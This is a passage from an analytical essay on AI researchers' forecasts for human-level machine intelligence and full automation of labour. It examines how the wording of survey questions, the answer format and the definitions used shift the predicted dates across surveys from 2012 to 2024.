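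The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated support the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard occupational categories. The largest were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Most of these are intellectually demanding. The list is also evidence against the idea that forecasts for FAOL are late because people think of physical work when they hear "occupation", because no category of manual trades is in the top five, although some healthcare work requires manual skill.

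The list isn't conclusive, because respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. This may have kept out priests and politicians, who would be obvious choices for someone thinking about adoption. A better test would ask both when machines could do each occupation and when they will. If people gave much earlier dates for feasibility, they had probably been mixing up feasibility and adoption.

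### When a job is more than its tasks

A researcher has to decide which problem deserves a year of work, notice when a result looks too good, and take the blame when it turns out to be wrong. Few people would call these tasks. If a "task" is something one person can describe and hand to another, machines might be able to do every task and still be unable to hold a job. FAOL would then be a harder milestone than automating every task, and the two groups' answers wouldn't contradict each other.

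If this reading is right, forecasts for a single occupation should show a gap between when AI can do its tasks and when it can do the job. The 2023 survey comes close to testing this. AI Impacts asked when AI could replicate a published machine learning study, and when, given only a one-sentence research question, it could run its own study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In the aggregate forecast, both become feasible before HLMI, and so before 2047, while the job of AI researcher is automated after HLMI.

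That fits the explanation well, but the questions differed in other ways. For the paper-writing task, the paper only had to be good enough for a conference to accept, and the task counted as feasible if a top laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. For the occupation, machines had to be better and cheaper than human researchers. This higher standard would give a later date even if a job were only a list of tasks. To isolate the effect of the word "occupation", a survey could list everything a surgeon does and put a different question to each of two groups. One group would be asked when machines will be able to do everything on the list better and more cheaply, and the other when machines will be able to replace the surgeon.

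AI Impacts didn't intend this narrow meaning of "task", but respondents had only the definition to go by. Researchers there wanted HLMI to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", which would hardly include a machine that couldn't decide what to work on.

### An experiment with eight versions

A single survey could test most of these explanations by randomly varying whether people are asked about tasks or occupations, whether they first have to think of the hardest example, and whether they are told to assume that science continues undisturbed. This makes eight versions. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, enough for about 310 in each group, which is three times as many as answered the FAOL question in 2016.

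If the earlier questions cause the gap, most of it should disappear when both groups think of a hard example first, or when neither does. If the assumption about science matters, adding it should make the FAOL date decades earlier. If the gap remains in every comparison, "task" and "occupation" must mean different things to people, and the surgeon test would be the next step.

Some respondents should also answer both questions, one after the other. Anyone who gave HLMI the earlier date could then explain why, or change one of the dates. It would be useful to know which date they changed, because logic alone can't determine which one is wrong. Someone who trusts the 2016 HLMI answers has to move FAOL to 2061 or earlier, while someone who trusts the FAOL answers has to move HLMI to 2138 or later.

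On present evidence, the run-up looks like the best explanation, though the broader meaning of "occupation" probably contributes too. Disruption looks like the weakest. According to Portfolio, the researchers still called the reason unclear in 2026, but thought differences in the definitions and questions might contribute.

### No belief, or an uncertain one

One possible conclusion is that AI researchers have no settled belief about when machines will be able to do everything, and make up a date when asked for one. Grace and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording have large effects, then "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide".

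Some details of the 2016 survey support this. Only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and 61% had given it a moderate amount of thought or less. The occupation questions also produced a contradiction among respondents who had studied in Asia. Their 50% date for automating every occupation was 104 years away, but their date for automating AI researchers was 109 years away. This group probably had only about thirty people, so chance may have played a part.

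Researchers seem to have real opinions about which work is harder to automate and whether progress is speeding up. They put the separate jobs in a sensible order, with truck drivers and salespeople first, then surgeons, then AI researchers, and the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. People who were making up numbers would not have produced these patterns. But researchers may not have an opinion about the year in which the very last task or occupation becomes automatable.

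The other conclusion is that the gap reflects real uncertainty, and that anyone reporting the survey should give a range. The HLMI question may lead people to think about the general pace of AI, and the FAOL question about the jobs that will take longest to automate. Both are relevant, and the survey assigned the questions at random, so there is no reason to think one group was better informed. For 2023 this would mean reporting "2047 to 2116", or pooling the two sets of answers as Adamczewski did. Grace and colleagues similarly report that respondents expected roughly human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than respondents had a year earlier, depending on the question.

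Reporting the range 2047 to 2116 is more honest than reporting 2047 alone, but readers can easily mistake it for an interval that probably contains the true date. Each date is a midpoint, the year by which one group thought its event was as likely as not to have happened. Different wordings can also produce dates outside this range. When the researchers extrapolated from the progress that respondents had seen in their own fields, the median projection in 2023 was 19 years, earlier than either direct answer.

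## Years, probabilities or progress so far

The 2016 survey also tested the effect of the question format. AI Impacts randomly split both the task group and the occupation group in half. One half of each group answered fixed-probabilities questions by giving years, and the other half answered fixed-years questions by giving probabilities.

In the 2022 and 2023 waves, AI Impacts gave each respondent one question format throughout the questionnaire to avoid confusion. It also asked respondents how far their own research area had progressed, which gives a third way of estimating when AI will reach human level.

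### Comparing the two halves

The raw answers from the two halves should match even before anyone fits a curve to them. Suppose the median answer to "how many years until a 50% chance of HLMI?" is 40. Half of those respondents then think HLMI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. If the respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years hold similar opinions, their median answer should be 50%, but in 2016 it was 30%.

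The 2016 medians allow nine comparisons of this kind, wherever both halves gave an answer for the same number of years.

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance according to the fixed-probabilities half | Chance according to the fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
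| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last to be automated | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

People asked for probabilities gave the lower chance, and therefore the later forecast, in eight of the nine cases, and the ninth was a tie. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern for most of these questions when it tested them on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

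The gap reaches 40 percentage points for surgeons and AI researchers, but it disappears for truck drivers ten years ahead. Perhaps people already had an opinion about self-driving trucks, while few had considered when a machine could do their own job. The occupation figures come from at most about fifty people in each half, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable.

Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040) for the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, and within 34 years (by 2057) for the half given fixed years. The combined date was 2047. The raw medians from that year, 20 and 40 years, also differ by a factor of two, so the curves fitted to the answers did not cause the difference.

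This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, since both waves mixed the formats equally, and Grace and colleagues point out that even the 34-year answer is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. But comparing dates doesn't work when surveys use different formats. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and their respondents' median date was 2040. The most comparable figure from the 2023 ESPAI is therefore also 2040, not 2047, although the ESPAI's definition of HLMI is much stricter and its analysts combined the answers differently.

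### The same test in two other surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that also assigned each respondent to one of the two formats. The survey's main question was about a slightly easier milestone, machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

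Zhang and her co-authors used regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result, to explain when each person thought the chance would reach 50%. People who were asked for years gave waits 57% shorter than people who were asked for probabilities. A researcher whose probabilities implied a wait of 50 years would be expected to give a wait of about 21 years (50 × 0.43) if asked for years instead. This gap is a little larger than the factor of two in the 2023 ESPAI.

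When Zhang and colleagues included only personal characteristics in the regression, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave waits 49% shorter than those who had taken it in North America. Once they added features of the survey, the only statistically significant predictor was which version of the question a researcher received.

The effect looks quite different in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public in May 2024. It asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there would be "something it is like" to be that system. Half the respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the other half gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

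Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats at the 50% point. The researchers and the public both gave a median of 2050 when asked for a year, and the curves fitted to the other half's probabilities also reach about 50% in 2050. But the curves differ almost everywhere else, as the median chances for AI researchers show.

| Year | Asked for probabilities at fixed dates | Asked for years at fixed probabilities |
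|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22% | 8% |
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2070 | 61% | 77% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

Asking for probabilities produced a flatter curve, with more chance of an early arrival and more chance of a very late one. The two formats gave about the same answer for 2050, but for 2034 the answer from people who gave probabilities was two and a half times as high, which is the opposite of the pattern in the ESPAI. The usual claim that asking for probabilities gives later dates therefore holds for surveys about human-level AI, but not for every question about the future of AI.

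### Why the format might matter

Random assignment shows that the format changes the answers. None of these surveys tested why, so every explanation is conjecture, though the results fit some better than others.

*Round numbers* are common in the data. In the 2016 survey, 20 of the 21 median waits for occupations, FAOL and HLMI are multiples of five. But rounding should push answers up about as often as down, so it shouldn't halve the expected wait. It might matter for unlikely events, where someone who thinks the chance is 2% answers 0%. It can't explain why the chance of automating surgery within fifty years was 90% in one half and 50% in the other.

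*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that a person has just seen. In the ESPAI, people who saw "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" gave later forecasts than people who saw the other format. Anchoring on those years should have made their forecasts earlier, because the numbers may hint that the event belongs in that period. The numbers in the other format could also be the anchor, if "50%" and "90%" suggest that the event is likely.

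A survey could test whether the years offered anchor people's answers by giving some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100. The typing error that gave respondents 40 years instead of 50 does not provide this test, because everyone asked for probabilities of HLMI saw the same wrong number. Zhang and colleagues offered 50 years to new respondents and 40 to people they contacted again from the 2016 survey, but the two groups also received different definitions.

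The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Karger and others (2023), cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI rather than when advanced AI would arrive. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. This shows that untrained people can be extremely suggestible about small probabilities, though AI researchers may be less so because they work with numbers.

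*Reluctance to give extreme answers* fits the results of the study of subjective experience well. People who avoid both 0% and 100% will overstate the chance that something happens very soon and understate the chance that it happens by a distant date, which flattens the curve. People who are asked for years may avoid naming very distant ones, which makes their curve steeper. The two curves would then cross in the middle, as they did at 2050.

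This explanation fits the ESPAI only partly. It may account for why people hesitated to call the automation of surgery nearly certain within fifty years. But the 2016 respondents did give extremely low answers, including a median chance of 0% that the job of AI researcher would be automated within ten years.

A related habit is answering "50%" to mean "I don't know". Dreksler and colleagues asked people to guess how others had answered, and the AI researchers' median guess for their colleagues' 2034 probability was 50%, when the actual figure was 25%. The researchers who guessed a year instead chose 2050, which matched their colleagues' actual forecast. In the ESPAI, this habit would have raised the low probabilities and made the forecasts earlier, so it can't explain why they were later.

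### A question that leaves out "never"

The fixed-probabilities question implies that the chance will reach 90% in some year. A person who thinks the event may never happen cannot honestly name that year. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this made their respondents' forecasts too early, because respondents had to enter a year for all three probabilities and had no "never" option, though they could enter a very distant year. The researchers therefore consider the answers for fixed dates more reliable.

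Respondents separately estimated the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. At least a quarter of the public put it at 70% or more, which leaves at most a 30% chance that such a system will ever exist. Any year those people gave for a 50% chance therefore contradicted their other answer.

The lack of a "never" option explains the later part of the curve better than the early part. It should have made the 10% dates earlier too, but the people who gave years were more cautious about the 2030s than the people who gave probabilities. The question about 2024 may be the reason. When people are asked how likely it is that AI already has subjective experience, they are prompted to consider that it might, and the researchers' mean answer was 12%. HLMI didn't exist when the ESPAI respondents answered, so their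 curves didn't start from a comparable probability.

In the ESPAI, people asked for a number of years could type "never", and in 2023 Grace and colleagues kept those answers and converted them to 100 million years. But typing "never" into a space meant for a number takes some confidence, and many people with doubts probably entered a large round number instead. The fixed-probabilities half therefore seems most likely to give earlier dates because its question implies that the event will happen. Showing a "never" box to a random half of that group would be an easy way to test this.

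If the explanation is right, the 2057 date deserves more weight than the 2040 date. The explanation isn't certain enough to justify dropping the earlier date. Many 50% dates in the fixed-years format lie beyond the last year offered, so they depend on the fitted curve.

### Hanson's method

The third approach does not ask for a date. AI Impacts took it from the economist Robin Hanson and says it approximates an "outside view", a forecast based on how long similar things have taken rather than on how one imagines the future.

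Respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels: where the area was when they started, where it is now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. The main question was what fraction of the distance from the first level to the third the area had already covered.

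If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, and it continues at the same pace, the remaining wait is:

remaining years = *t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

If a researcher has seen 10% of the distance covered in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate.

When the fraction is small, a slight change in it greatly alters the result. If the same researcher had answered 5% instead of 10%, the remaining wait would be 380 years. An answer of 20% would make it 80. Few people could say with confidence whether their field has come 5% or 10% of the way, but the lower answer adds 200 years to the wait. In 2023, three respondents answered 0%, which would have meant dividing by zero. Grace and colleagues replaced their answers with a tiny positive number, which implies a wait of billions of years. Waits that long would greatly inflate an average but have little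 effect on a median.

AI Impacts reports that when Hanson used his approach, it suggested much longer waits than direct questions did. One reason could be that a direct forecast can allow for future breakthroughs, while the extrapolation counts only progress a researcher has seen. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and may make the same mistake about their field.

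AI Impacts plotted the dates implied by the 2016 answers but didn't state a median. The 2023 median of 19 years doesn't fit the method's reputation for late dates. It is slightly longer than the 17 years from those asked directly for years, and much shorter than the 34 from those asked for probabilities.

Shorter careers and faster progress could explain this. Someone with eight years of experience would need to have seen about 30% of the distance covered to arrive at a remaining wait of 19 years, since 8 × 0.7 / 0.3 is just under 19. That is much faster than 10% in 20 years, but it would be an understandable estimate from someone who joined the field in 2015 and answered a year after the release of ChatGPT. People also tend to enter research areas that are moving quickly, so the method probably samples too few slow ones.

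The 19 years also refer to an easier event than HLMI. Each researcher answered about their own area, and a median of 19 means half of the answers imply human-level performance within that time. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest area. If three areas need 10, 20 and 180 years, the median is 20 years, but HLMI takes 180. Even if each researcher extrapolated perfectly, the median would be too early for HLMI, and its closeness to the direct answers may be a coincidence.

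### Progress that speeds up

The projection assumes a constant pace, but most respondents think the pace has increased. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023 thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. In the same three surveys, 10%, 18% and 17% thought the first half had been faster.

Acceleration can change the result greatly. Suppose the 10% covered in 20 years was 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second. If the pace stays at the level of the second decade, the remaining 90% takes 135 years. If it continues to double every decade, the next three decades cover 13%, 27% and 53%, and the area reaches human level in about 30 years. An answer of 10% is therefore consistent with 30 years, 135 years or, at the average pace of the past 20 years, 180 years.

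AI Impacts asked only which half had been faster, not by how much, so nobody can correct the individual projections. Some of the reported acceleration might also be an illusion, because recent advances are easier to remember than old ones, and researchers may understand the importance of new work better once they have some experience. A pace that has doubled can also fall again if the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved.

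### A fraction of what?

The method also depends on a distance that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a speech recognition system got 40% of words wrong twenty years ago and gets 10% wrong now, while people get 5% wrong. Its progress could reasonably be measured in percentage points or in halvings of the error rate. In percentage points, it has covered 30 of the 35 points, or 86% of the distance, and at the same rate will match people in a little over three years. In halvings, it has completed two of the three it needs, or 67%, and the last will take ten years.

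Speech recognition has an error rate and a human score to compare it with, but for an area such as planning or common-sense reasoning, each respondent has to imagine what "roughly human level" would look like. That picture may change as the field advances. When a program masters a task that once seemed to require intelligence, researchers often discover how much else people can do, and they raise their standard for human level. Someone who would have said in 2010 that the field was halfway there could truthfully say the same in 2023, despite a great deal of progress.

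Researchers who entered the same area in the same year should give similar fractions, because they are estimating the same stretch of progress. Comparing their answers would show how much of the projection comes from the field's history and how much from each researcher's idea of its endpoint.

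## Most tasks or nearly all tasks, 2017 to 2019

If the date for human-level machines depends on the tasks that are slowest to automate, leaving a few of those tasks out of the definition should make the date much earlier. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested this by asking the same people about several different shares of human work. Two other surveys from these years also used definitions that left out some tasks, but each had different respondents. It is hard to see any effect of an easier definition by comparing one survey with another.

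### Half of all tasks, 90% or 99%

The researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences. ICML and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) took place one after the other in Stockholm, and a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI), which included that year's AGI conference, took place in Prague. The researchers collected 406 email addresses, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague, and received 203 replies. Of these, 164 were complete, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. They then discarded seven from people with jobs such as sales and journalism.

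The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI systems, working collectively, to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. They also estimated when a single system could do 90% and 99%. The researchers left out 50% for a single system because they couldn't picture one that was broadly capable but could do only half of these tasks.

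The table gives the median waits in years, counted from 2018.

| Share of tasks | Done by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For many systems working together, the 50% dates are therefore 2028, 2043 and 2068.

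*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version, repeats the estimates of 25 and 50 years. Its abstract also gives 15 years for a 10% chance that AI could do 99% of tasks, but the earlier table has 25 or 30. The 15 may come from the row for a single system that could do 90% of tasks. The new title is misleading because respondents estimated what AI could do, not how many workers it would displace.

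### The last nine percentage points

The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018. According to these medians, it would take 25 years to get from there to 90% and another 25 to get from 90% to 99%. Progress would average 2.7 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.36 in the second.

That sounds like a dramatic slowdown, but it looks different if one counts the tasks that machines still can't do. Their share falls from 78.5% to 10% in the first 25 years and from 10% to 1% in the next 25. The number of halvings in each period is:

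log₂(78.5 / 10) ≈ 3.0 and log₂(10 / 1) ≈ 3.3

The share of tasks remaining halves about every eight years in both periods, so the answers are consistent with machines mastering a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, the remaining share falls by a factor of ten about every 25 years, and machines would reach 99.9% around 2093. On a list of 10,000 tasks, 100 would remain at 99%, and only one would remain by about 2118. Nobody in the survey gave that forecast, and it is doubtful that a complete list of tasks can exist, but the calculation shows how much later the date could be for every task than for 99% of them.

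The equal waits appear in the medians but not in the averages, which are 65 years for 90% of tasks and 78 for 99%, probably because a few people gave very late dates for both. The averages also put a single system doing 90% of tasks almost five years before many systems doing so together, which makes no sense, so the medians seem more trustworthy. But the medians leave out people who answered "never", who numbered 15 for 99% of tasks and 6 for 90% with many systems. Counting these as very late answers would probably make the gap larger.

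Respondents also saw the percentages in ascending order. Someone who had just written "25 years" for 90% had a strong hint to write a bigger number for 99%, and 50 is an obvious choice. The survey shows that people expect the last tasks to take much longer when they compare the two thresholds, but the gap might not be 25 years if each person saw only one.

The forecasts depended about as much on who answered as on the threshold. HLAI attendees gave a median of 15 years until a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks. After adjusting for job, region and gender, the researchers found that this group's forecast times for 90% and 99% of tasks were roughly half as long as those of the Stockholm attendees. For 50% of tasks, their times were about a third shorter, with weaker statistical evidence of a difference.

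### Experts and readers of an article about poker

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 was too early because so many of their respondents worked on AGI. In early 2017, he used their definition of HLMI in a survey of 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he surveyed 548 readers of the news site The Conversation, who followed a link in an article about a poker program that had beaten top players. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives the medians.

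| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors accidentally swap the 50% dates of the two expert groups in their summary.

Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the options. The experts' 90% dates fall in the open-ended category after 2100, and he doesn't state what end date he assumed for it, so readers can infer little more from those dates than that they are after 2100.

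Walsh later used a single date in public, 2062. UNSW (2018) reported his view that AI would match human intelligence by then, in an announcement that mentioned adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence. He told Baku magazine that 2062 was the median of 300 colleagues' estimates of when machines would be as smart as humans. But they had estimated when machines would do *most professions* as well as a *typical* person, which is a lower standard.

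The experts were also more cautious about jobs. The average robotics expert expected 29 of 70 occupations to be at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 31 for the average AI expert and 36.5 for the average reader. Experts and readers disagreed most about economists, whose job 12% of experts and 39% of readers thought likely to be automated. Walsh attributes the experts' caution to their later dates for HLMI, but that doesn't explain why their dates were later. He also wants the public to hear more about technical obstacles such as handling objects, common sense and understanding language, which suggests he thinks the experts knew about difficulties that the readers didn't.

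If so, people with technical training should give later dates than other members of the public. *High-level machine intelligence*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), allows a rough test. It reports 2,000 Americans' estimates of the chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2026. The 195 with a computing or engineering degree were only slightly more cautious, giving a median chance of 50% by 2028, compared with 54% for the others. Both groups gave 70% by 2038. They differed much only for 2068, when the median was 73% for those with such a degree and 88% for the others.

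This result gives Walsh's explanation weak support at best, though having a computing degree is not the same as working on AI. The result also makes it less likely that the readers gave early dates merely because they were drawn to an article about AI. GovAI doubts that different definitions explain the gap between researchers and the public, partly because a pilot survey that supposedly used the ESPAI definition gave similar results. But the pilot definition, as GovAI quotes it, requires only the intelligence of an average human, so the pilot doesn't settle the question.

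By 2026 the public no longer always expected AI advances sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median date for AI success at eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' date. This is only one narrow event, but the result doesn't fit well with the explanation that people expect AI early because they don't know the obstacles.

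### More than 90% of tasks in 2019

Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. They received 524 replies (20%), of which 289 contained usable forecasts of HLMI. The survey's definition of HLMI required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of what current occupations involve. In aggregate, respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

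Their figure for the effect of question format looks too high. They report that waits were 57% shorter among people asked to give years, based on a regression coefficient of −0.570, but that coefficient applies to the logarithm of the wait. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, waits were 43% shorter, and a wait of 50 years would become about 28, not 21.

The researchers also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. This group saw the stricter 2016 definition again, and its aggregate 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a big shift in little more than three years, but the group is so small that the change could easily be due to chance.

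Forecasts for specific achievements mostly moved the other way, with the new respondents giving earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 for the 2016 group. Their date was earlier even though the 2019 question required someone to have done it and made it public, while the 2016 question required only that a leading lab could do it. But respondents who expected the milestones sooner did not tend to expect HLMI sooner.

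Zhang and her co-authors think the bestseller forecast may reflect advances in language models based on the transformer, a neural network design. The last replies arrived in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. All three surveys were conducted before large language models came into wide use, so quoting their forecast dates as current expert opinion would be misleading.

### The definition or the respondents

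| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, AI experts, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents, 2019 | More than 90% of tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
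| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, recontacted respondents, 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

Of these differences, only the 25-year gap between 90% and 99% of tasks in the 2018 survey clearly comes from the definition, because the same people answered both questions in the same format. Even so, seeing the two thresholds in order may have exaggerated the gap.

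Müller and Bostrom's date is 21 years earlier than the one from Walsh's AI experts, even though both surveys used the same definition. Walsh's suspicion about AGI researchers probably explains part of the gap, but even the most cited AI authors in the earlier survey gave a median of 2050, 11 years before the date from Walsh's experts. Walsh's respondents also had to judge 70 occupations before they reached the HLMI question, and thinking about particular jobs may have made their dates later, as it seems to have done in the ESPAI. If so, the readers would have given a date even earlier than 2039 without the occupation questions.

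Walsh's AI experts and the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave the same date, 2061, for very different events. Stranger still, the 2018 survey's median wait for 99% of tasks was 50 years, longer than the 2016 median of 40 years for all tasks among people who were also asked for a number of years. Differences between the respondents might explain this, but it's also likely that people who see only one definition don't think much about the difference between nearly all tasks and all of them.

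The 2018 and 2019 surveys' forecasts for 90% of tasks are 17 years apart. In 2018 everyone was asked for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and more than a quarter of the complete replies came from HLAI attendees. In 2019 half the respondents were asked for probabilities, and machines had to beat the median worker instead of matching a typical human. A rough correction for format assumes that the 41-year wait in 2019 is the geometric mean of the waits the two formats would give separately. On that assumption, people asked for years would have given about 31 years, much closer to the 25 years of the 2018 survey. The remaining six years could come from the tougher standard, the respondents or both.

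The 2019 survey also allows a comparison between definitions. The recontacted group's date was 16 years later than the new group's, but some of that gap already existed in 2016, when the people later recontacted gave 2062 and the whole sample gave 2058, calculated by the 2019 method. The stricter definition might explain the remaining 12 years or so, though 49 people are too few to be sure.

This makes it harder to tell whether opinion changed between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and her co-authors interpret the full-sample dates, 2058 and 2060, as stable. But the 2019 event was easier to achieve, so its date should have been earlier if beliefs had stayed the same. Either the new respondents paid little attention to the 90% threshold, or researchers had become more pessimistic and the easier definition masked the change. Giving the old definition to a random half of the new sample would have shown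 which explanation was right.

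## How researchers' dates moved, 2022 to 2026

Changes in researchers' views are easier to track from 2022 onwards, because AI Impacts kept the definition of HLMI and almost all the questions the same. The date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of HLMI had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but it became much earlier in the next two waves.

The details of the 2022 and 2023 waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those of the 2024 wave from Portfolio.

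| Wave | Fieldwork | Whom AI Impacts invited | Invitations | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at two venues | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | The 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

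The 4,300 is an estimate based on the number of replies and the response rate. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to only half of the authors because it had to share the addresses with another survey. The two dates for that wave probably differ only because of rounding. Grace and colleagues give 2060, but they also give the wait as 37 years, which would make it 2059.

Researchers in the 2022 wave already gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. In the 2023 wave, that date moved to 2027, a much smaller shift than in the 50% date.

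### Why the date fell by 13 years

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after leaving out the most extreme answers, on the responses of people who were asked to answer in years. The p-value was 0.0001, meaning that if opinions hadn't changed, random sampling would produce a gap at least this large about once in 10,000 tries. However, the test can't detect whether a different kind of person chose to reply in 2023.

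The venues added in 2023 do not seem to explain why respondents expected HLMI sooner than in 2022. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted only researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). However, 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

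If the NeurIPS and ICML authors had still given 2060, the newcomers, who made up the other 42%, would have had to give about 2029 to make the combined date 13 years earlier. This rough estimate treats the combined date as a simple weighted average (13 / 0.42 ≈ 31 years). A 31-year gap between the two groups would be hard to overlook.

For each survey, AI Impacts contacted people who had published the year before, so nobody knows how much of the shift came from people changing their minds and how much from newcomers to the field. Following the same respondents over time would answer this. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2019, but with only 49 people.

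The remaining explanation is that events between the two waves changed respondents' views. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers saw a general-purpose language model do things they had not expected so soon. In the same period, two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. Respondents may have reacted to the new systems or to the public discussion about them.

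Predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both waves and later for the other 11. Grace and colleagues rank the near-term milestones by how much earlier their predicted dates became. Writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list comes first, followed by translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document. Writing simple Python code also ranks high, while folding laundry and assembling LEGO rank near the bottom. This is roughly what one would expect if language models had impressed people. The exceptions include a robot that outruns the fastest people over five kilometres, which is in the upper half of the ranking, and a good high-school history essay, which is in the lower half.

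The expected dates for the tasks moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but the two shifts may have been similar in proportion. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to move. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If a task was seven years away in mid-2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, the wait in October 2023 would be a little under five years, also about a third shorter.

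Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. The dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later. Yet the date for HLMI, when machines could do everything, was 14 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers probably base that date on a general impression of how fast AI is moving rather than on a count of the tasks that remain, and ChatGPT could easily have changed that impression for thousands of them at once.

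### Answers from December 2024

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the fourth wave of AI Impacts' survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, so AI Impacts can't be right in describing the fourth as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

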